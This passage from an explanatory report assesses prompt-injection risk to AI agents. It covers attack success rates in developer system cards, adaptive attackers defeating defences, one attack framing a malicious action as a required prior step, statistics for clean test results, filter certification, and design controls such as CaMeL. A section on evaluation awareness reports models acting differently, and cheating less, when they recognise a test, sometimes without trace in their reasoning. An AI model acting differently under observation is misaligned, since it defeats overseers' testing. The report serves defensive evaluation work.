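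One of the defences, *spotlighting*, uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Another, *prompt sandwiching*, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that request. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with ready-made attacks, the success rate against these defences was as low as 1 per cent. The search program raised it to more than 95 per cent for both. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so reminding the model of the user's request does not counter it.

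Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of expense. They also tested each defence on its own, while a company would normally combine several. Their 90 per cent success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a criminal would succeed, but it is strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks does not prove a defence works. A fixed list is still useful for finding weak models, since a model that fails against old attacks will presumably fail against new ones.

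### What the developers report

AI developers publish a *system card* with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from a later competition. The benchmark had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

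Anthropic published a second set of results for Opus 5 on September 1, in its system card for another model, Claude Fable 5.1. The table combines the results from both cards. All figures are for the model with *thinking* switched on, meaning it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Safeguards against injection | Success rate | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
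| Gray Swan benchmark, July | None | 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | None | 4.8 per cent within 15 attempts | Not given |
| Coding, first attacker, July | None | 0.56 per cent of attempts | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, first attacker, September | None | 2.68 per cent of attempts | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | None | 90.93 per cent of attempts | 40 of 40 |
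| Coding, stronger attacker, September | Probes | 18.21 per cent of attempts | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, September | None | 0.18 per cent of attempts | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, July | None | 3.70 per cent of attempts | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, July | Auto mode | 0 per cent of attempts | 0 of 129 |

*Probes* inspect the text a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. *Auto mode* combines these probes with a second classifier, which blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

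#### A better attacker

The largest increase in the table, from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent, came from changing the version of the attacking program. Judged by the first result alone, Opus 5 would have seemed nearly immune. Both coding tests used Gray Swan's program Shade, which had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the first version on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, and trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks.

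Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive, because Shade had practised on the scenarios it would face. A real attacker usually does not know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may reveal the attack. This is a fair reason not to treat 91 per cent as a forecast, but it applies less to an agent that a vendor sells to hundreds of companies, since an attacker could subscribe and practise on it too. Anthropic will use the stronger attacker as its main coding test from now on, so the scores in its next cards may look much worse than July's even if the models have improved.

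#### Safeguards, and a safeguard that backfired

Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent, though Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The same probes helped Claude Sonnet 5 much less, reducing the rate from 19.47 to 15.76 per cent. A vendor therefore cannot assume that a filter will help one model as much as it helped another.

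The rise from 0.56 to 2.68 per cent with the first attacker came from *fallbacks*, which the September tests included for the first time. Anthropic has classifiers that detect requests that could help with hacking or biological weapons. If they block a request to one of the newest models, an older model can answer instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8, which resists injection less well, produced 57 per cent of the valid responses to requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in this test, and its rate was about 0.3 per cent in both months.

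Fallbacks affected Fable 5.1 even more. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87 per cent of attempts against it, all through responses by the older model. About 64 per cent of requests went to the older model, so Shade succeeded in nearly nine tenths of those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. The results still show that a safeguard against one danger can make another worse, and that a test result reported for one model may reflect another model's responses.

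On the Gray Swan benchmark, fallbacks made no noticeable difference to Fable 5.1. Opus 5's score on the benchmark rose from 2.0 to 4.8 per cent, more likely because Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in September.

#### Thinking

Letting a model think before it acts can make attacks more or less likely to succeed, depending on the setting. In the July card, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of coding attempts with thinking and 17.44 per cent without. In the browser, they succeeded in 31.5 per cent with thinking and 17.8 per cent without.

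Some of the July figures were also wrong. Gray Swan later found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the newest Claude models had used thinking, because the default setting had changed. For Opus 5 in computer use, the measured attack success rate without thinking was 0.39 per cent in July and 3.57 per cent in September. The September tests also included fallbacks, but the corrected setting is more likely to explain the increase, since the rate with thinking fell over the same period. The July figure was about a ninth of the September one, even though it came from a well-known testing firm and a developer that publishes more than most. An auditor would do well to check a test's settings before discussing its results.

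#### Which kind of agent is weakest

Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rates of any Claude model so far on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 0.1 per cent for one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15. Most successful attacks were in computer use, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding and 0.0 per cent for tool use. Shade, by contrast, succeeded in 56.87 per cent of coding attempts but only two of 2,800 attempts in computer use. In Gray Swan's original competition, tool use was the weakest setting for most models, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in computer use.

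No general ranking of these settings is reliable, because the weakest one changes with the attacks. The 0.0 per cent for tool use best matches an agent that works through tools, like the invoice agent, but it comes from fixed attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* gives most reason to distrust that kind of result. Anthropic's two cards report adaptive tests with Shade only for coding and computer use.

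These figures will also soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks, announcing it on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

#### Who publishes what

In early 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer that published numbers on prompt injection. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, broke down attack success rates by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguards. In one restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, but that result alone would be misleading because attacks succeeded far more often when the model operated a computer through its screen. In that setting, with thinking and without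 safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent.

Anthropic's cards also contain figures for its rivals' models. In July, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest attack success rate of these models on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 20.0, 30.4 and 43.9 per cent. On the larger September benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among the rivals, at 9.2 per cent, and most others scored between 24 and 53 per cent. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so these figures can't be used to rank the current models.

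Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic leaves out models that contestants attacked during the contest. Those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because some of the attacks target their particular weaknesses. Anthropic could not control whether rival models had extra safeguards, because Gray Swan tests them through their public services.

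Customers see less of the attack data than developers do. After the original competition, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the British and American institutes the full data. It released only 95 attacks to the public, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Withholding the rest is sensible because criminals would use them. But a customer who wants to know how well a vendor's agent resists the strongest known attacks has to ask the vendor, which may know only what its model provider chooses to share.

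### Whether browser injection is solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted the last row of the table, where no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's Boris Cherny was more careful in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and saying it was very hard to inject successfully. The card describes preventing injection as a continuing priority.

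There are good reasons to take the result seriously. Professional attackers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic kept the scenarios out of the model's training. It also chose scenarios in which the agent was sure to encounter the injected text, so the zero can't be explained by agents never seeing it. A program checked whether each attack had worked. Even without safeguards, attackers succeeded at least once in only 11 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 5, compared with 81 against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

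But the zero is due more to auto mode than to Opus 5. Attackers succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts against another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, when it had no safeguards, and in none when it had auto mode. Sonnet 5 also scored zero, and attackers succeeded only once against Opus 4.8. A company that buys access to Opus 5 and builds its own browser agent cannot claim the same result unless it has an equivalent of auto mode. It should also measure how much legitimate work the safeguard blocks, since a filter that stopped every action would also score zero. Anthropic's injection results do not include that figure.

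The attackers were also too weak to show that the problem is "solved". They had only ten attempts in each scenario. On another test, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 per cent after one attempt to 63 per cent after a hundred, according to The Decoder. In July, Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive. In September, it said that for a revised set of 110 scenarios, the attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. If the July attacks were developed in the same way, they were not adapted to Opus 5 or to auto mode. The coding results show how much difference a better-prepared attacker can make, but Anthropic has published no browser test with an attacker like the stronger version of Shade.

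Even in September, the safeguards did not stop every attack. One attack got past auto mode on Claude Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. No attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 with auto mode. Anthropic checked all the successful browser attacks by hand and found that they were in low-severity scenarios.

In mid-2026, attacks that professionals had written against earlier models very rarely got past Anthropic's best browser safeguards. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and it could be enough for a browser agent that can do little harm. But browser injection is not solved the way parameterised queries solve SQL injection, because auto mode has to detect an attack, either in the incoming text or in the outgoing action, and an attacker can try to get past both classifiers.

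A public bounty would be a harder test, because strangers could attack the current model directly and change their methods when an attack failed. Anthropic reported results from live bounties in earlier system cards. In July, it wrote that it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5. The injection results in its September card for Fable 5.1 include none from a bounty.

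## What a test result says about a particular deployment

Suppose a vendor attacks its own invoice agent 60 times and every attack fails. The attacks' true success rate could be zero, or it could be a few per cent and the vendor was lucky. A short formula gives a plausible upper limit for the true rate, but it assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the customer will face, and injection tests seldom meet either condition.

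### How much a clean result rules out

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 5 per cent, 60 attempts would all fail about 1 time in 22, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence against a rate that high. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 1 time in 20. The highest rate that survives is

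upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 attempts this comes to 4.9 per cent, which is called a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. The 95 per cent means that someone who always uses this method will set the bound too low in at most 1 test in 20. It is not the probability that this particular agent is safe.

The formula works best for an ordinary audit sample. If an auditor picks 60 of the year's changes to bank details at random and finds a recorded phone call for each, staff may still have skipped the call for up to 4.9 per cent of changes, or nearly 100 in a company that makes 2,000 a year.

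Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, the result in The Decoder's headline. This gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower the bound to 0.23 per cent, even though the test included no more scenarios.

Very low attack success rates take a lot of testing to establish. To show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, a tester needs 2,995 independent trials without a success. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total.

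Some researchers use a stricter convention. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested whether safety filters notice instructions to robots that are harmful only by implication. For a filter that flagged none of 51 instructions, the paper gives an upper bound of 7 per cent on the true flagging rate, while the formula above gives 5.7 per cent. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula, as a two-sided 95 per cent interval does, gives 7 per cent. A customer comparing two vendors' bounds should check that both used the same convention.

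### Why attempts within a scenario are not independent

In the July coding test of Opus 5, the attacking program made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 0.56 per cent of them. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. The successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of scenarios.

We should expect the outcomes of attempts in a scenario to depend on each other, because the attempts share the same task, tools and goal. If a model is very unlikely to edit bank details while it summarises mail, the hundredth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Adaptive attackers add to the dependence, since they base each attempt on the last and keep using whatever works.

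Dziemian and colleagues collected 272,000 attempts from only 41 scenarios. These attempts are strong evidence about how 13 models behaved in those scenarios, but much weaker evidence about how they would behave in an untested one, such as work in a company's own accounts department.

A test with few scenarios can also produce odd results, such as attacks succeeding more often with safeguards than without them. In Anthropic's November 2025 computer-use test, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 85.7 per cent of scenarios without safeguards and in 92.9 per cent with them. That difference is probably a single scenario out of 14, because every 200-attempt result in the test is a multiple of one fourteenth.

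*PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, handles the problem by resampling. Where several attacks share a task, a program draws whole tasks at random from the results, keeps all the attacks on each, and recalculates the success rate. The spread of the rates over many repetitions shows how much the result depends on which tasks the testers chose. If no attack succeeded, resampling can't help, because every resample will also have a success rate of zero. A tester can instead use the formula with the number of scenarios as *n*.

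*PACE* takes two other precautions that a customer could ask a vendor to take. It does not average success rates across benchmarks, because they define success differently. It also reports technical failures separately, because a careless tester might count it as a successful defence when an agent times out before reading the planted text.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again, which makes an eventual success more likely. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. These are the best-known figures on repeated attempts, but they are a year old and Anthropic has since replaced the model.

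Gray Swan built the benchmark behind these figures from an earlier competition, keeping the attacks that had worked on several models. Those attacks are harder to resist than a random selection. Anthropic charted the results twice, once for indirect injections alone and once with direct attacks and jailbreaks added. The Decoder does not specify which version it used, so the figures are a better guide to how the rate grows than to its level for an agent that reads email.

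If attempts were independent, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, which is about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The first figure is close to the observed rate, but the second is far too high.

Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain this. If 37 per cent of scenarios were immune and each attempt in the other 63 per cent had a 7.5 per cent chance of success, the average chance of at least one success would be 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred, by which point almost every vulnerable scenario would have been breached. These invented numbers fit the published figures closely, but that does not prove that any scenario is immune, because an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would rarely succeed in a hundred.

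If an attack always worked in 4.7 per cent of scenarios and never in the rest, its success rate would still be 4.7 per cent after a hundred attempts. A first-attempt success rate of 4.7 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from 4.7 to 99 per cent after a hundred attempts. A vendor that wants to claim resistance to persistent attackers has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts.

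### The invoice agent's yearly loss

A company that wants to estimate its loss should therefore count attackers as well as emails. Suppose that 20 attackers a year target the invoice agent and that each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, over all the emails they send. These inputs are invented. The expected number of successes is

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^20 = 33 per cent

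If each successful attack costs £400,000, the expected loss is £160,000 a year, four times the £40,000 that the company tolerates. A limit outside the model that caps the cost of each attack at £5,000 would reduce the expected loss to £2,000 a year.

The £160,000 annual loss is an average that no single year will match. In two years out of three the company will lose nothing. In a given year, there is a 27 per cent chance of one successful attack, costing £400,000, and a 6 per cent chance of two or more. If the attackers copy one another's methods, losses will occur in fewer years but will be much larger when they do.

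The table varies the number of attackers and their chance of success.

| Attackers a year | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one success | Expected loss at £400,000 per success | Expected loss at £5,000 per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 per cent | 33 per cent | £160,000 | £2,000 |
| 100 | 2 per cent | 87 per cent | £800,000 | £10,000 |
| 20 | 0.2 per cent | 4 per cent | £16,000 | £200 |
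| 20 | 20 per cent | 99 per cent | £1.6m | £20,000 |
| 100 | 20 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | £8m | £100,000 |

In practice, the cost of a successful attack matters most because it is the only one of the three inputs that the company can set itself, although doubling any of them doubles the expected loss. Attackers decide how many of them will try. The estimate of their chance of success could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, given that a better attacking program raised the rate against Opus 5 from under 3 to over 90 per cent. With the cap, the expected loss is tolerable in every row except the last, whereas without it the loss is tolerable only in the row where each attacker's chance is 0.2 per cent.

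The cap also reduces the evidence that the company needs. Without it, each success costs £400,000 and the company can tolerate one every ten years, so each of the 20 attackers must have no more than a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 598 trials with no successes, in each of which a simulated attacker makes as many attempts as a real one would. With the cap, each success costs £5,000 and the company can tolerate eight a year, or a 40 per cent chance for each attacker, so six trials with no successes would be enough. Without the cap, even a test of 129 scenarios with no successes would be too small, because each attacker could still have up to a 2.3 per cent chance of succeeding, which allows an expected loss of £184,000 a year.

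This depends on the cap limiting the total loss from one hijack. If it limits only the size of each payment, a hijacked agent could make 80 payments of £5,000 and cost the company £400,000 again.

### Better attackers, new models and different data

A confidence bound accounts for the chance that the trials were an unlucky sample, but not for the more serious problem that real attacks may differ in kind from those tested.

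Real attackers may be better than the testers. In November 2025, Anthropic warned that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better than its tests suggested. In its own computer-use test, for example, Opus 4.5 with thinking switched on resisted every attack, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. Because the test had only 14 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate was 19 per cent. Less than three months later, attacks on its successor, Opus 4.6, had a 78.6 per cent success rate with 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat.

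Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Either the new model was much weaker in this setting or the attacks had improved. Anthropic had said it would develop stronger attacks because Opus 4.5 had resisted all the existing ones, so better attacks are probably at least part of the explanation. A customer who had relied on the 19 per cent bound would have badly underestimated the risk, even though the bound was calculated correctly.

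A model update can also change the rate, even if the attacks stay the same. The company can rerun its test after each update, but a short test will reliably catch only a large change. If an update raises the success rate from zero to 1 per cent, 60 independent attempts have a 45 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and it takes 299 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. If the rate rises to 20 per cent, 14 attempts give the same 95 per cent chance. A company whose other controls let it tolerate a rate of 20 per cent can therefore check each update with a short test, but one that needs a rate below 1 per cent has to repeat most of the original test.

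Tools and data also matter, as Opus 4.6's very different results in coding and computer use showed. How well a filter works also depends on the text it screens. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) tested four ready-made filters on two public collections of text. BIPIA hides instructions in outside content such as an agent might read, while Deepset contains attacks typed directly by users. Meta's Prompt Guard let through 78 per cent of the harmless texts in BIPIA but only 14 per cent of those in Deepset. Google's Model Armor missed 94 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA and 72 per cent in Deepset.

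*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector on data unlike their training data and found that no type was best in every case. The results also depended heavily on the threshold, the score above which a detector blocks a text. A detector can score nearly every attack higher than nearly every harmless text and still fail in use, because a threshold that suits one source of text may be wrong for another. For example, a threshold chosen on news articles might block many genuine supplier emails, which often contain instructions such as "please pay by Friday".

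### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. If a model is more careful in tests than in real use, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the real one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that models acting on such awareness could invalidate the link between evaluation and deployment.

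There is good evidence that the newest models notice when they are being tested. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators had used tools that read a model's internal states on transcripts from its behavioural audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether the effect made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

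In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But a similar effect in injection tests would matter a great deal.

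In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. Some of the gap may therefore come from models inferring the wrong purpose and acting to satisfy it.

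Further evidence suggests that recognising a test may not by itself change a model's behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. However, other models may notice a test without mentioning it. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its written reasoning. A tester who searches the reasoning for the word "test" could miss this.

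None of these experiments measured resistance to injection. A model that detects signs of a test may check more carefully for planted instructions, or it may follow them because it treats the money as imaginary. A tester can measure the effect by running the same attacks twice, once in an obviously artificial inbox and once in a realistic one.

Tests built from real material are harder for a model to recognise as tests. The AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's use of a coding agent and ran them in its test environment, to separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* replays real conversations with a new model, with identifying details removed. The owner of the invoice agent could similarly plant attacks in copies of last year's supplier emails and run them through a copy of its system. This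 would also remove most of the differences in tools and data between the test and the deployment, although the quality of the attacks would still depend on the skill of the people who wrote them.

### Certifying a filter's error rate

In November 2026, Jawad and colleagues published a procedure that both chooses a filter and certifies its error rate. The filter is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt has it answer "block" or "allow" for each text. The owner sets the highest share of attacks that the filter may miss, and the procedure looks for the prompt that lets through as much harmless text as possible within that limit.

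The simpler of Jawad and colleagues' two versions, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from one part of the data and tests each on a second part. For each candidate, it calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the rate of missed attacks, which works for any number of misses. If there are no misses and the permitted chance of error is 5 per cent, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so CPS divides the total permitted chance of error, which Jawad and colleagues set at 10 per cent, equally among them. It rejects every candidate whose bound exceeds the owner's limit and certifies nothing if none remain.

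The second version, CRISP, rewrites its prompts in response to their results. This would normally make the statistics unreliable, because a prompt tuned to the test data looks better than it is. CRISP avoids this by releasing only limited information about those data during the search and stopping when it has used up a fixed allowance.

Jawad and colleagues tried both versions on the two injection collections, with each of two models as the filter and limits of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations and CPS in 8. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on texts that neither version had used. The researchers also ran CRISP on 50 random divisions of the BIPIA data at each of the 20 and 30 per cent limits. It certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 prompts stayed within their limits.

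However, a strict limit also blocked many harmless texts. With a limit of 10 per cent and the newer of the two models, CRISP's filter missed 1 per cent of the attacks in BIPIA but let through only 78 per cent of the harmless texts. At that rate, the invoice agent's filter would hold up about 44,000 genuine emails a year. With a limit of 30 per cent, CRISP's filter missed 18 per cent of attacks, and the invoice agent's filter would still hold up about 22,000 genuine emails a year.

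The guarantee assumes that future attacks are independent random draws from the same population as the certification data. An attacker who studies the filter breaks that assumption. Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks or in the model can also invalidate the certificate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of such filters, distinguishes a guarantee under stated assumptions from a justification for relying on it in an application. For the invoice agent, that justification would need to include a reason to think criminals will send emails like those in BIPIA.

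Jawad and colleagues also tested a persistent attacker, though their guarantee does not cover this test. They took 30 attacks and produced up to 100 variants of each, for example by scrambling letters or burying the instruction in harmless text. The strictest CRISP prompt let through at least one variant for at most 7 per cent of the attacks, compared with 80 per cent for a prompt from an ordinary optimiser. But 7 per cent of 30 is only two attacks, which is consistent with a true rate of nearly 20 per cent. The same CRISP prompt had also blocked 42 per cent of the harmless texts in BIPIA. In addition, the researchers did not adapt the variants to the filter's answers, as a skilled attacker would.

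The company could apply the same statistics more safely to its phone check than to prompt injection, where nobody can draw a random sample of next month's attacks. A random sample of calls is easy to draw, and next month's calls will probably resemble last month's if the staff and the procedure stay the same.

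## Controls that limit what a hijacked agent can do

A company can limit what attackers gain by hijacking its agent, even if it doesn't know how often they will do so. In its August 2026 list of risks to language-model software, OWASP tells designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

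OWASP's data support this advice better than they support ranking prompt injection as the top risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP combined a vote of practitioners with data from 7,714 incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten, which OWASP attributes to companies' existing efforts to stop it. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, and both the vote and the incident data supported that placement.

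### Why a rule gives different evidence from a success rate

Suppose the company's payment system refuses any payment above £5,000 unless an employee has approved it. A tester can read the code for this rule and then try £5,000, £5,000.01, a negative amount, a foreign currency and two requests at the same moment. The payment system receives only a supplier number and an amount, so the tester doesn't have to guess how an attacker will word an email. Unlike an attack success rate, the result also remains valid when the model is updated or attackers improve.

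*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, contrasts deterministic controls like this one with probabilistic ones, such as classifiers that flag attacks. It suggests using both, because deterministic controls alone may restrict an agent too much.

A deterministic rule can be enforced correctly and still leave a route open. In EchoLeak, the browser enforced its list of approved addresses, but data could still escape because one approved service forwarded requests elsewhere. A payment limit would fail similarly if the agent could pay through a batch upload that nobody had thought to restrict. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A limit in the payment system applies to every payment that reaches it, including those that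 would bypass a limit in the agent's own software.

### Taking away access

*Least privilege*, the oldest of these controls, means giving a program only the access its task requires. OWASP recommends minimising an agent's tools, what each tool can do, and the permissions each tool has. The company could remove the invoice agent's tool for editing bank details, replace a general database search with a lookup of one supplier's open invoices, and give the agent read-only credentials.

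OpenAI's guide uses its own invoice agent to show what permissions can miss. The agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to sign contracts. The guide therefore considers an agent's *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the invoice agent as first described, that effect is redirecting every supplier's payments. A reviewer can work this out from the list of tools and limits without testing the model.

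David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email an invoice to the company but cannot look up what it owes to other suppliers, so an agent that has read the stranger's email should not be able to either. The company cannot rely on the sender's address to set privileges, because criminals forge addresses and take over mailboxes. The privileges also have to stay low for as long as the stranger's words remain in the prompt. Under a strict reading of the rule, the invoice agent could not do its job in one pass, because it has to compare each invoice with the company's records. The company would have to split the work between a part that reads email and a part that consults records.

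Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a coarser test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and should need approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, has no access to real private data, or can write only to trusted recipients.

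The invoice agent has all three properties. It has to read strangers' emails and consult company records, so the company should restrict what it can change or send. The Rule of Two is useful for quickly checking a design, but it is less reliable when text outlasts a session. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an injection can remain in an agent's memory and reappear later. If the agent reads an email in one session and saves a note in the supplier's file, it may treat that note as trusted company data in a later session with access to payments. Meta says that following the rule is not sufficient, and that the rule does not cover less severe results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

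### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design in which the model that decides what to do never sees untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and tests it on newer models. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Tom's Timber if it matches the order.

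1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program:

```
email  = latest_email("Tom's Timber")
amount = reader("What is the total due?", email)
if amount == order_total("Tom's Timber"):
    pay("Tom's Timber", amount)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email`, without showing it to the planning model.
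3. A second model, the *quarantined* model, reads the email and returns the total. It has no tools, so an injected instruction can change its answer but cannot make it do anything else.
4. The software tags every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The amount inherits the email's tag because the quarantined model took it from the email.
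5. Before each tool call, the software runs a *policy*, a piece of ordinary code that inspects the values and their tags. A policy could refuse to pay any account number that came from an email, or refuse to send private data to someone who has no right to read it.

#### What CaMeL guarantees

If the software works as designed, the agent can make only the tool calls in the program, which the planning model wrote from trusted information. An email can affect which branch of the program runs and what values it uses, but it cannot add a step. The program above has no line that edits bank details, so no email from Tom's Timber can make it edit them. In a related result, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of such agents, changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted, so a policy can safely rely on that test.

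CaMeL does not guarantee that the values are right. An attacker who controls the email can make the quarantined model return any total. Here the third line of the program protects the company by requiring the total to match the order, but without that line the program would pay whatever the attacker chose. If the employee asks for a summary of the email, the attacker can in effect write the summary. The policies stop only the misuse that somebody anticipated. CaMeL also needs the employee's request to be trustworthy. An employee who pastes text from a web page into the request may be giving an attacker's words to the planning model.

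CaMeL also makes agents less capable, because the planning model has to write the whole program before it sees any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional work to four specialised ones. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. Even these results required the researchers to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

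A loss of 13 points would be serious for a general assistant, but it matters less for an invoice agent that repeats a few tasks, because engineers can write its program once and check it.

#### When agents call other agents

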